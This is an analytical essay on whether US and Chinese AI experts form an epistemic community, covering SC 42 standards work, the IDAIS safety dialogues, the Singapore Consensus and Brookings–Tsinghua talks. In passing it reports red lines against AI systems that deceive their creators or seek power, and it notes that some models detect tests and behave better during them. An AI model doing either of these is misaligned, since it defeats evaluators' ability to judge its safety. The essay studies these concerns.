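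Some of its members were strategists, including economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. Others were physicists, many of whom had worked in wartime laboratories. In passages quoted in *Adler: The Emergence of Cooperation* (2008), a reader's summary of the article, Adler describes one group in the community that blamed superpower hostility on conflicting national interests and another that thought the weapons themselves caused tension. But both groups wanted arms control in the short term, and hardly anyone in either rejected the other's recommendations. Adler's community was therefore a set of factions allied against common opponents, so it fits Haas's second test only loosely.

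The experts argued that defences could make both countries less safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union has 100 missiles and believes it needs all of them to be able to reach their targets to deter an American attack. If the United States builds a defence that stops half of them, the Soviet Union needs 200 missiles for 100 to get through. The United States then sees 200 missiles and wants a larger defence. Both have spent a great deal of money, and neither is safer. A treaty that limits defences removes this reason to build more missiles.

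Many people in Washington disagreed. Some strategists believed that a nuclear war could be won, and most senior officers found the new theories odd because they seemed to imply that Soviet forces should perhaps not be targets. The arms controllers gained influence partly through official posts. Jerome Wiesner, for example, directed the staff of a 1957 government study that convinced him the United States couldn't protect its population in a nuclear war. He joined the President's Science Advisory Committee and later became President Kennedy's science adviser. Adler credits the community with helping to persuade Congress, working out bargaining positions for the ABM negotiations, and proposing ways to verify an agreement.

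Its members also took their ideas to the Soviets. In 1958 scientists from both sides met in Geneva to discuss how to detect nuclear tests, and the Western experts often expected to persuade their counterparts by logical argument. Less formal talks had begun the year before at the first Pugwash conference, a meeting of scientists from both blocs. Von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, reports that such talks sometimes served as an unofficial channel between the governments. In 1964 American scientists told Soviet colleagues, including Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, that an ABM system wouldn't work against a determined opponent and would start a race between offence and defence. The Americans proposed a treaty to limit such systems.

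The Soviet government took several years to change its position. When the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made a similar argument at a summit in New Jersey in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected it and defended a country's right to protect its people. Formal talks began in 1969. The treaty of 1972 limited each side to two ABM sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each.

Soviet scientists plausibly brought the American argument home and eventually persuaded their leaders, but the leaders also had other reasons to change their minds. The missile defence system they were building around Moscow was expensive and couldn't have stopped a large attack, and in 1969 the US Senate narrowly allowed an American system to go ahead. They could have begun to fear a race in defences even without the Pugwash conferences.

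In the discussion below *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, the author says that if the scientists' talks had any effect, they were necessary for Soviet negotiators to propose extensive limits and be enthusiastic about them. The author doesn't consider the talks necessary for the treaty itself, because ordinary bargaining might have produced similar limits. On this view, experts can change a government's negotiating position without changing the agreement it eventually reaches.

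An American community of experts developed the ideas, the American government chose them as the basis for negotiations with the Soviets, and they then became a treaty. People usually imagine SC 42 working differently, with experts from rival countries developing ideas together in a committee. The treaty didn't end the rivalry, since both sides went on adding nuclear warheads, but it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

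### Did the experts make the difference?

James Sebenius, a scholar of negotiation, argued in the same special issue that experts seldom get their way through knowledge alone. In Dunlop's account of his argument, people who already share the experts' beliefs form a "natural coalition", which is usually too small to prevail. To turn it into a "winning coalition", the experts have to bargain with people who don't share their beliefs, just as other political groups do.

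The Mediterranean case fits this description well. Haas himself says that several groups of scientists joined the ecologists without accepting all their beliefs, and Adler and Haas say that the ecologists' programme was broad enough for other groups to benefit from supporting it. A marine chemist who wanted a new instrument could vote for the plan without caring about ecology. Sebenius's argument implies that a government's support for an expert proposal is weak evidence that the experts persuaded it, although the experts still mattered because somebody had to propose the plan.

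A related difficulty is that the experts' advice may match what powerful groups already wanted. Haas proposed a laborious remedy, in which researchers identify the community's members, use early publications and testimony to establish what they believed, and trace whom they advised and when. The researchers then compare governments that had such advisers with governments that didn't, and look at policy before, during and after the experts' involvement. The most convincing cases are ones where experts went against the interests of the people who paid them. Haas mentions a company's atmospheric scientists, who stuck to their findings on ozone when these were bad for its business.

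Governments also choose which experts to listen to. Haas accepted that leaders may ask for advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to blame if it fails, but he thought the experts could still change the policy. Dunlop's research on growth hormones for cattle shows that governments can also use experts to maintain opposing policies. American and European expert communities interpreted the same scientific evidence differently, and each side cited its own experts to defend its rules. Dunlop also describes a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union, which found that their policy preferences varied with their political values and their country, despite their training in the same science.

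Even complete agreement among experts may not lead to cooperation. According to Haas, new research convinced people in negotiations on world commodity markets that a joint scheme wouldn't benefit everyone, and the attempt at coordination collapsed. AI experts could similarly agree that a proposed standard was useless. Their governments would learn this from them and have less reason to cooperate.

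### Cross on internal cohesion

Mai'a Cross tried to rescue the theory from some of these objections. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, thinks scholars have spent too much effort on whether a given community exists and too little on how strong it is. Her hypothesis is that a community has more influence if it is internally cohesive, because governments pay more attention to experts who speak with one voice. She proposes four ways to measure cohesion:

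- how competitive the members' selection was, and how thorough and similar their training;
- how often they meet, and whether they also meet informally in small groups;
- whether they follow the same professional norms, including norms for reaching consensus;
- whether they have a common culture, in the sense that they identify with one another.

A community doesn't need to score highly on all four. Good professional norms can help members reach a compromise even when they disagree on the substance.

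Cross's best example concerns senior military officials who represent their countries in the European Union. She reports that when they receive firm orders that would break a consensus the group has already reached, they often stay away and send a deputy to read out the orders. This lets them deliver their government's position without losing their standing with colleagues.

Cross also disputes the importance of uncertainty. Governments are uncertain about most international issues most of the time, so uncertainty can't explain why experts succeed on some issues and fail on others. A crisis may lead officials to consult experts without making them more likely to take the advice. She points out that many epistemic communities work inside governments, which answers critics who doubt that experts can reach decision-makers.

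Cohesion helps explain why two groups with equal expertise might have unequal influence, but interests still matter. A united group can fail because its advice is too expensive, and Cross accepts that political conditions determine how hard a community's task is. The European officials she studied work for governments that have already agreed to make many decisions together. A Chinese or American official who evaded instructions in the same way would take a much greater personal risk. To test her hypothesis fairly, researchers would have to measure a group's cohesion before they knew whether it had succeeded, since a successful group may look more united afterwards than it was.

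### What the theory predicts for AI standards

If American and Chinese AI experts form one epistemic community, or two national communities that talk to each other, their influence should depend on the subject. The examples below apply the theory's conditions to AI.

| Condition | More influence | Less influence |
|---|---|---|
| Officials are uncertain | They want safe AI agents but don't know how to test them | They have already decided what a model may not say |
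| Experts agree | Laboratories in both countries get the same results from the same test | Experts disagree about which kind of error matters more |
| Officials listen | The experts advise the people who write the rules | The experts report only to their employers |

If Cross is right, the first condition should matter less than the other two. According to her summary of earlier research, experts have more influence over how a debate begins than over the final decision, and more when they can cite respected numbers. An AI standard should therefore affect governments most if the experts finish it before either government commits to a rule.

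The theory also predicts that expert work will cause national positions to converge. Suppose the US government wants companies to test AI agents only before release, while the Chinese government wants only regular inspections afterwards. Experts from both countries then run trials and find that each method misses dangerous behaviour that the other detects. If both governments later require both methods and their officials cite the trials, that would support the theory, unless the governments had agreed on this before the trials or each simply copied the European Union.

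A comparison with other countries would help test whether experts change what states want. If they do, governments whose officials worked closely with the experts should change their positions sooner than other governments, as in Haas's study of the Mediterranean. The evidence would be stronger still if a government adopted the experts' recommendation against the wishes of its own leading companies, because neither lobbying nor concern about relative gains would easily explain that.

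To show that experts had changed what a government wanted, researchers would have to look beyond matching votes in SC 42 to regulations, procurement rules and negotiating positions. They would also have to check whether any change lasted. If a policy disappears as soon as one sympathetic official leaves, the experts had that official's support but hadn't changed what the government wanted.

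## Whether US and Chinese AI experts form one epistemic community

American and Chinese engineers from companies and research institutes write AI standards together in committees such as SC 42, while researchers from both countries who study the dangers of advanced AI meet at conferences and in unofficial dialogues. Peter Haas's four tests for an epistemic community (shared values, causal beliefs, standards of validity and a policy aim) give different results for the two groups.

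### The standards delegates

SC 42's delegates come closest to passing the test of validity. American and Chinese engineers have to agree on how to calculate a model's errors to write a standard on performance measures, and they can check one another's calculations. They probably also share some causal beliefs, such as how gaps in training data lead to mistakes. But evidence doesn't settle every disagreement. When the engineers can't agree, national bodies vote, and a text can pass even if experts from several countries still think it is wrong.

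The experts show less sign of shared values. In 2024 the American mirror committee included Lockheed Martin, Google and a small charity concerned with existential risk, whose delegates could all support a clear standard for different reasons. Many of the companies want to sell their products abroad, but that is an interest, and Haas's test requires a shared principle. Delegates may also care personally about making AI fair or safe, but their drafts and votes don't show whether they do. A survey would be the simplest way to find out.

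The delegates fail the last test more clearly, because they have no common plan for what governments should do. One company may hope that a voluntary standard will make a law unnecessary, while another may want a text that a regulator can copy. Haas classifies people who share causal beliefs but not principles as a profession, and that term suits the delegates better.

### What the safety researchers have agreed

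The researchers' best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started them in October 2023. Yao and Zhang work at Tsinghua in Beijing, Russell at Berkeley and Bengio in Montreal, so the dialogues are more Chinese-Western than Chinese-American.

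At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five "red lines". These cover AI systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators or help to develop weapons, among other things. In Venice that September, the researchers proposed requiring developers to show their own country's authorities that a system would not cross such lines. In their statement, which appeared in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they also suggested that governments could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards. Yao signed the statements from the first three meetings, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton signed two of them, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

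A meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 dealt with deception by AI systems. The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, dealt with misuse (Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026)). The researchers there warned that within a year people with little technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could manage, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. They called on governments to recognise such misuse as a common threat and coordinate to prevent it.

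A larger group has agreed on what to study. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries on 26 April 2025. It combines existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and NIST, and was revised after several rounds of comments.

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They grouped the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release and preparing society for failures. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. The contributors included staff from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta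 and Microsoft, and from the Chinese companies Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and Ant Group. The Singapore effort therefore attracted some of the leading American developers that Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees had said were missing from the standards process.

The third channel is a Track II dialogue, meaning regular unofficial talks between experts. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held one on AI and national security since October 2019. More than 40 people attended the fourteenth round in Munich in February 2026, where they worked on the meaning of "loss of control", according to CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round* (2026). The participants differ from those in IDAIS. China-US Focus observes that most participants in recent Track II dialogues on AI have been foreign-policy and military people, with few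 technical experts.

### A glossary with two sets of definitions

The most tangible product of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is a glossary. The participants found early on that without common definitions, it was hard to understand each other's views precisely (Brookings 2025). Brookings published the American part, *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), in August 2024. The Americans added nine terms in March 2025 and one more on 20 January 2026.

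Each side writes and publishes its own definitions for what people sometimes call a shared glossary. In the February 2025 round, the two teams proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and then each defined nine of them (Tsinghua CISS, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)*, 2025). Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that the aim was both to agree on definitions and to understand why the two sides' definitions differ.

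The American definitions come mostly from military and government texts. For example, the Americans define an existential risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. They cite a book on American defence planning in the 1960s for the thresholds. Many AI safety researchers use the term for human extinction or something close to it, so even two Americans could misunderstand each other. The glossary helps people notice such differences, but it isn't evidence that they have the same beliefs.

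### How the researchers do on the four tests

The safety researchers come closer to Haas's definition than the delegates do, though mainly because a small group of them agrees on a good deal.

| Test | Standards delegates | Safety researchers who meet across borders |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Not shown | Passed by those who signed the IDAIS statements |
| Causal beliefs | Probably passed on narrow technical subjects | Partly passed: more agreement on what could go wrong than on how likely it is |
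| Standards of validity | Mostly passed, though votes settle some disputes | Partly passed: common methods, but unreliable tests of advanced models |
| Policy aim | Failed | Passed by IDAIS, less clearly by the Singapore group |
| Missing evidence | A survey of delegates, and drafts with comments | A survey that includes researchers who don't attend or sign |

People who sign a statement on red lines evidently think preventing such harm matters, but they chose to attend and may not be typical of AI researchers in either country. The agreements also aren't independent. All four founders of IDAIS sat on the steering committee for the 2026 Singapore document, along with Chris Meserole, who had helped found the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. This overlap makes the group more cohesive in Mai'a Cross's sense, which could add to its influence, but several joint statements may reflect the views of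 much the same people.

Causal beliefs are the most doubtful of the four. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a collection from the Chinese side of the Track II dialogue, Lu Chuanying points out that Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, two prominent Western AI scientists, disagree on whether large models can lead to artificial general intelligence. A researcher who thinks they can't has less reason to worry that today's methods will soon produce a system beyond human control. The disagreement doesn't follow national lines, so there might be two rival epistemic communities, each with American and Chinese members.

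The researchers can have influence even if they disagree about causes. Adler's arms controllers disagreed about why the superpowers were hostile but still wanted much the same treaty. Misuse may be the easiest subject for a similar alliance, because someone who doubts that AI will escape human control can still believe that it helps hackers. Loss of control is a harder subject. The scientists in Beijing agreed on what should never happen, but not on how to tell when a system was getting close. Two years later, in 2026, the Singapore group still listed "defining clear, operationalizable red lines" as a research priority.

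The standard of validity is similarly hard to apply to testing. Scientists in both countries can run the same benchmark on the same model and compare results, but some models can now detect when they are being tested and may behave better than usual. If a model passes, one researcher may conclude that it is safe and another that it noticed the test. The Singapore Consensus treats this as an urgent problem, so its contributors agree that testing isn't a good enough way to settle arguments about the most advanced models. Ozone scientists had better instruments to settle their disagreements by the time governments acted.

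### How much American and Chinese researchers work together

Joint papers are a rough measure of how closely the wider research communities are connected. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) drew almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021, and another 1.2 million papers that cited them, from a public database. It counted how often researchers in each pair of countries wrote together and cited one another.

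Raw counts can mislead because large countries have more of everything. In 2021 Italian researchers wrote 198 AI papers with French colleagues and Tunisians wrote only 52, but the French papers made up almost 15% of Tunisia's international total and about 5% of Italy's. The researchers therefore built a model in which countries choose partners at random, given how much each collaborates overall and with how many countries. They compared the real figure for each pair with the model's:

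z = (actual number − expected number) / standard deviation

Suppose the model predicts that two countries will write 1,000 papers together, with a standard deviation of 50. Then z is 3 if they write 1,150 papers and −2 if they write 900. Gallo and his co-authors counted a tie as significant if z averaged more than 2 from 2017 to 2021.

By this measure the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but the two had no significant tie with each other. They had also been drifting apart since 2000. Their joint papers and citations increased, but more slowly than expected from the growth of each country's research. Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China, while France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both.

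*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. This and the earlier finding can both be true, because the two countries produce so much research that they can write more papers together than any other pair and still fewer than the model predicts.

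Political rivalry is only one possible reason for the gap. Gallo and colleagues also found no significant ties among the most productive European countries, such as France and Germany, which are close allies. Major research countries may tend to work with smaller partners. Rivalry would be a more convincing explanation if the American–Chinese drift had accelerated after a political shock, such as the American investigations of Chinese researchers that began in 2018.

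The figures also cover all of AI and stop in 2021, before ChatGPT and IDAIS. For AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and kept that position in the later years for which they had complete data. Most American papers on AI safety had no foreign co-author. Co-authors may also want different policies, so co-authorship is better evidence of common methods than of common aims.

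### Which safety research rivals can share

Even experts who agree completely may be unable to work together if their research would help a rival build more powerful systems. Bucknall and his colleagues considered four ways in which joint safety research could backfire:

- it could advance AI capabilities everywhere;
- it could help the rival more than oneself;
- it could reveal other national secrets;
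- it could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a weakness in shared software.

They then looked at four areas of research. The table gives an example of each and one of the dangers they discuss.

| Area | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking a claim about the data used to train a model | A rival builds in a hidden way to cheat |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A government or company uses the process for its own advantage |
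| Infrastructure | Sharing computers for safety experiments | A rival uses them to build more capable systems |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The testers reveal sensitive methods or weaknesses |

They judged verification and protocols to be easier subjects for cooperation than the other two. An inspector who verifies a claim needs to learn only whether it is true. An evaluator tries to find out everything a model can do, and good evaluators know how to get the best performance out of it. The prompt "think step by step" once greatly improved models' answers on many tasks, so an evaluator who shared such a trick would have helped a rival improve its model.

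The risk depends on the details, though. Two countries could build a test for biased or false answers without revealing much, and the researchers don't advise against all joint evaluations. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security while verifying something harmless. None of the 22 authors worked at a Chinese institution, so the ranking may not match Beijing's. A Chinese official might worry more about verification, which could reveal how many advanced chips China has.

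The ranking is encouraging for SC 42, because protocols mostly record existing knowledge. Standards committees are also best at this kind of work. The ranking is less encouraging for the safety researchers, who worry most about cyberattacks and biological weapons, because testers in both countries would have to withhold a lot of information on those subjects. The researchers can still agree that such misuse is dangerous, and perhaps on how to report it, but they will find it harder to convince one another with evidence.

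### Do the same people sit in both groups?

If safety researchers also sat on standards committees, they could bring their ideas to SC 42 directly. Some organisations are active in both fields. Microsoft and Huawei each had a contributor to the 2026 Singapore document, and both have links to the American mirror committee, Huawei through its subsidiary Futurewei.

Individual experts are harder to trace. Wael William Diab, David Boyd, Ning Sun, Stephen Kwan and Lingzhong Meng have all led work in SC 42, and none of them is among the Singapore contributors. Their absence is weak evidence that the two groups are separate, because SC 42 has more than 800 experts. A proper comparison would need the names of the experts in SC 42 and on each mirror committee, and of the participants in each dialogue.

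At least two of the Singapore contributors know standards work well. Sebastian Hallensleben has chaired the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act. Elham Tabassi led the development of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework before she moved to Brookings. They could tell the other contributors how standards committees operate, though their participation is not evidence of a direct link between SC 42 and American and Chinese safety researchers.

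The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary does not appear to have entered any standard. SC 42 published its own terminology standard in 2022, two years before the glossary appeared. The only visible influence runs the other way, since the American team took its definitions of "robot" and "transparency" from NIST documents. The team also wrote that none of its definitions was official and that government policy would replace them.

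The subject matter is another obstacle. Much of the glossary concerns weapons, targeting and military escalation, which a committee of software companies has little reason to define. The committee is more likely to define "loss of control", because companies that test AI agents need to know what to look for. It is also more likely to define "incident", which the American glossary doesn't define and the two governments left undefined when they agreed on a reporting channel in September 2026.

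### Research that survived but rarely reaches policy

Yaqi Li's *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), a runner-up in an essay contest, argues that American and Chinese researchers kept working together on AI governance while cooperation between their governments collapsed. He thinks they could do so because private foundations can pay for such work without sponsorship from either government. Cooperation on climate, by contrast, depended on presidents and special envoys, and it shrank when they lost interest. Li also believes that both countries face the same risks, that no mature international body assesses them, and that many of the researchers know one another from places like Oxford.

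The record of meetings supports Li's claim that the dialogues survived. He also says they intensified, but he gives examples instead of measuring how much joint research the two sides did in different years. He overstates the lack of an international body, since 30 countries, including the United States and China, had taken part in a scientific report on AI safety by May 2024.

Li himself says the main weakness is that the research seldom reaches policymakers. In Washington, he writes, the researchers who attend the dialogues work largely apart from the analysts who brief Congress on competition with China. There is no mechanism for bringing the glossary's definitions into NIST's work. This weakness comes from the independence he admires, which lets a foundation keep a dialogue going when relations are bad but also means that no official has to read the results.

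Li's proposed remedy starts with standards, where he wants people from the dialogues to act as liaisons to NIST and to TC260, a Chinese committee for security standards. He also wants governments to hire more of them and ask them for briefings. His example of a successful move into government is Jade Leung, who went from AI governance research at Oxford to become chief technology officer of Britain's AI safety institute. Her move illustrates the last step in Haas's theory well, but in Britain rather than the US or China. In arguing for the glossary, Li praises its definition of "frontier model", but the American version has no entry for the term.

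Experts probably have better access to officials in China. The day after the scientists agreed on their red lines in Beijing, they presented them to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. But the officials may only have been polite to famous visitors, and their enthusiasm doesn't show that policy changed. A Chinese regulation that used the red lines and that officials traced to the meeting would be stronger evidence.

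The American Track II participants include people who know how government works. R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass, both former officials, discussed the dialogue in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman said that officials don't have time for 100-hour discussions and 50-page studies, and rely on outside experts to suggest where policies might overlap. This is close to Haas's account of why governments turn to experts. But Edelman also said that Track II talks can't claim better access than official ones, and that governments keep "total deniability" about the results. Governments can therefore use ideas from the dialogue without acknowledging them, which makes its influence hard to trace.

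The timing of the London meeting makes its influence hard to judge. In April 2026 the scientists urged governments to treat AI-enabled cyberattacks as a common threat, and in May the two presidents agreed to hold talks on AI. Someone in either government may have read the declaration, but by then officials had many other reasons to worry about AI and hacking, and the two governments would probably have agreed to talks without it.

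### Whose opinion is an expert giving?

Haas's theory assumes that experts tell governments what they have learned from their research. An American official may doubt that a Chinese expert is doing this. Li notes that a Chinese network for AI safety research, launched in February 2025, includes two institutes with direct government ties. Staff from one of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, also contributed to the 2026 Singapore document. Li says Western researchers have to consider whether a Chinese co-author is offering independent analysis or an official message before deciding what kind of project is feasible.

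Xiao Qian's essay in the Tsinghua collection shows why outsiders can't easily tell whether US and Chinese experts form one epistemic community. She writes that many experts in both countries have similar fears about AI, including its use in cyberattacks and biology. She also writes that China has repeatedly shown itself open to dialogue and that Washington needs to change its mindset, and she doesn't criticise Beijing. Xiao may believe all of this, but an official who wanted to present China as the more reasonable power could have written the same thing.

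The same doubt applies to employees of American companies, though for a different reason. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to models that they keep private. When their staff warn about models that anyone can download and modify, they may be reporting what they have found, but they are also describing a danger in their competitors' products. Alibaba has released many such models, so it is somewhat reassuring that one of its employees contributed to a Singapore document that treats them as a special risk, although contributors don't necessarily agree with every sentence.

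Some American employees are willing to alarm the public about their own industry. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned on 29 July 2026 that they "could be close to automating AI research" and that progress might outrun people's ability to control it. These employees seem to resemble the atmospheric scientists in Haas's account who stuck to findings that hurt their employer. But company leaders signed too, so the warning may have matched company policy for some employees, and calling a technology extremely powerful doesn't always hurt the business of those who make it.

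American and Chinese experts face unequal pressures. An American engineer who contradicts her employer may lose her job, but she can take another or move to a university, whereas a Chinese expert who contradicts the government on a sensitive subject may have no employer who can protect him. American officials are also under orders. The White House, for example, told NIST's staff to remove subjects from their risk framework. In each case, statements are most informative when they go against the interests of the speaker's employer or government.

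Independence matters less if the purpose is to learn what the other government thinks. Li suggests that Americans should treat the dialogues as a source of intelligence, and an expert who accurately repeats Beijing's position is useful for that. But such an expert can't play the role Haas had in mind, which is to bring home an argument from abroad and persuade officials that they were wrong.
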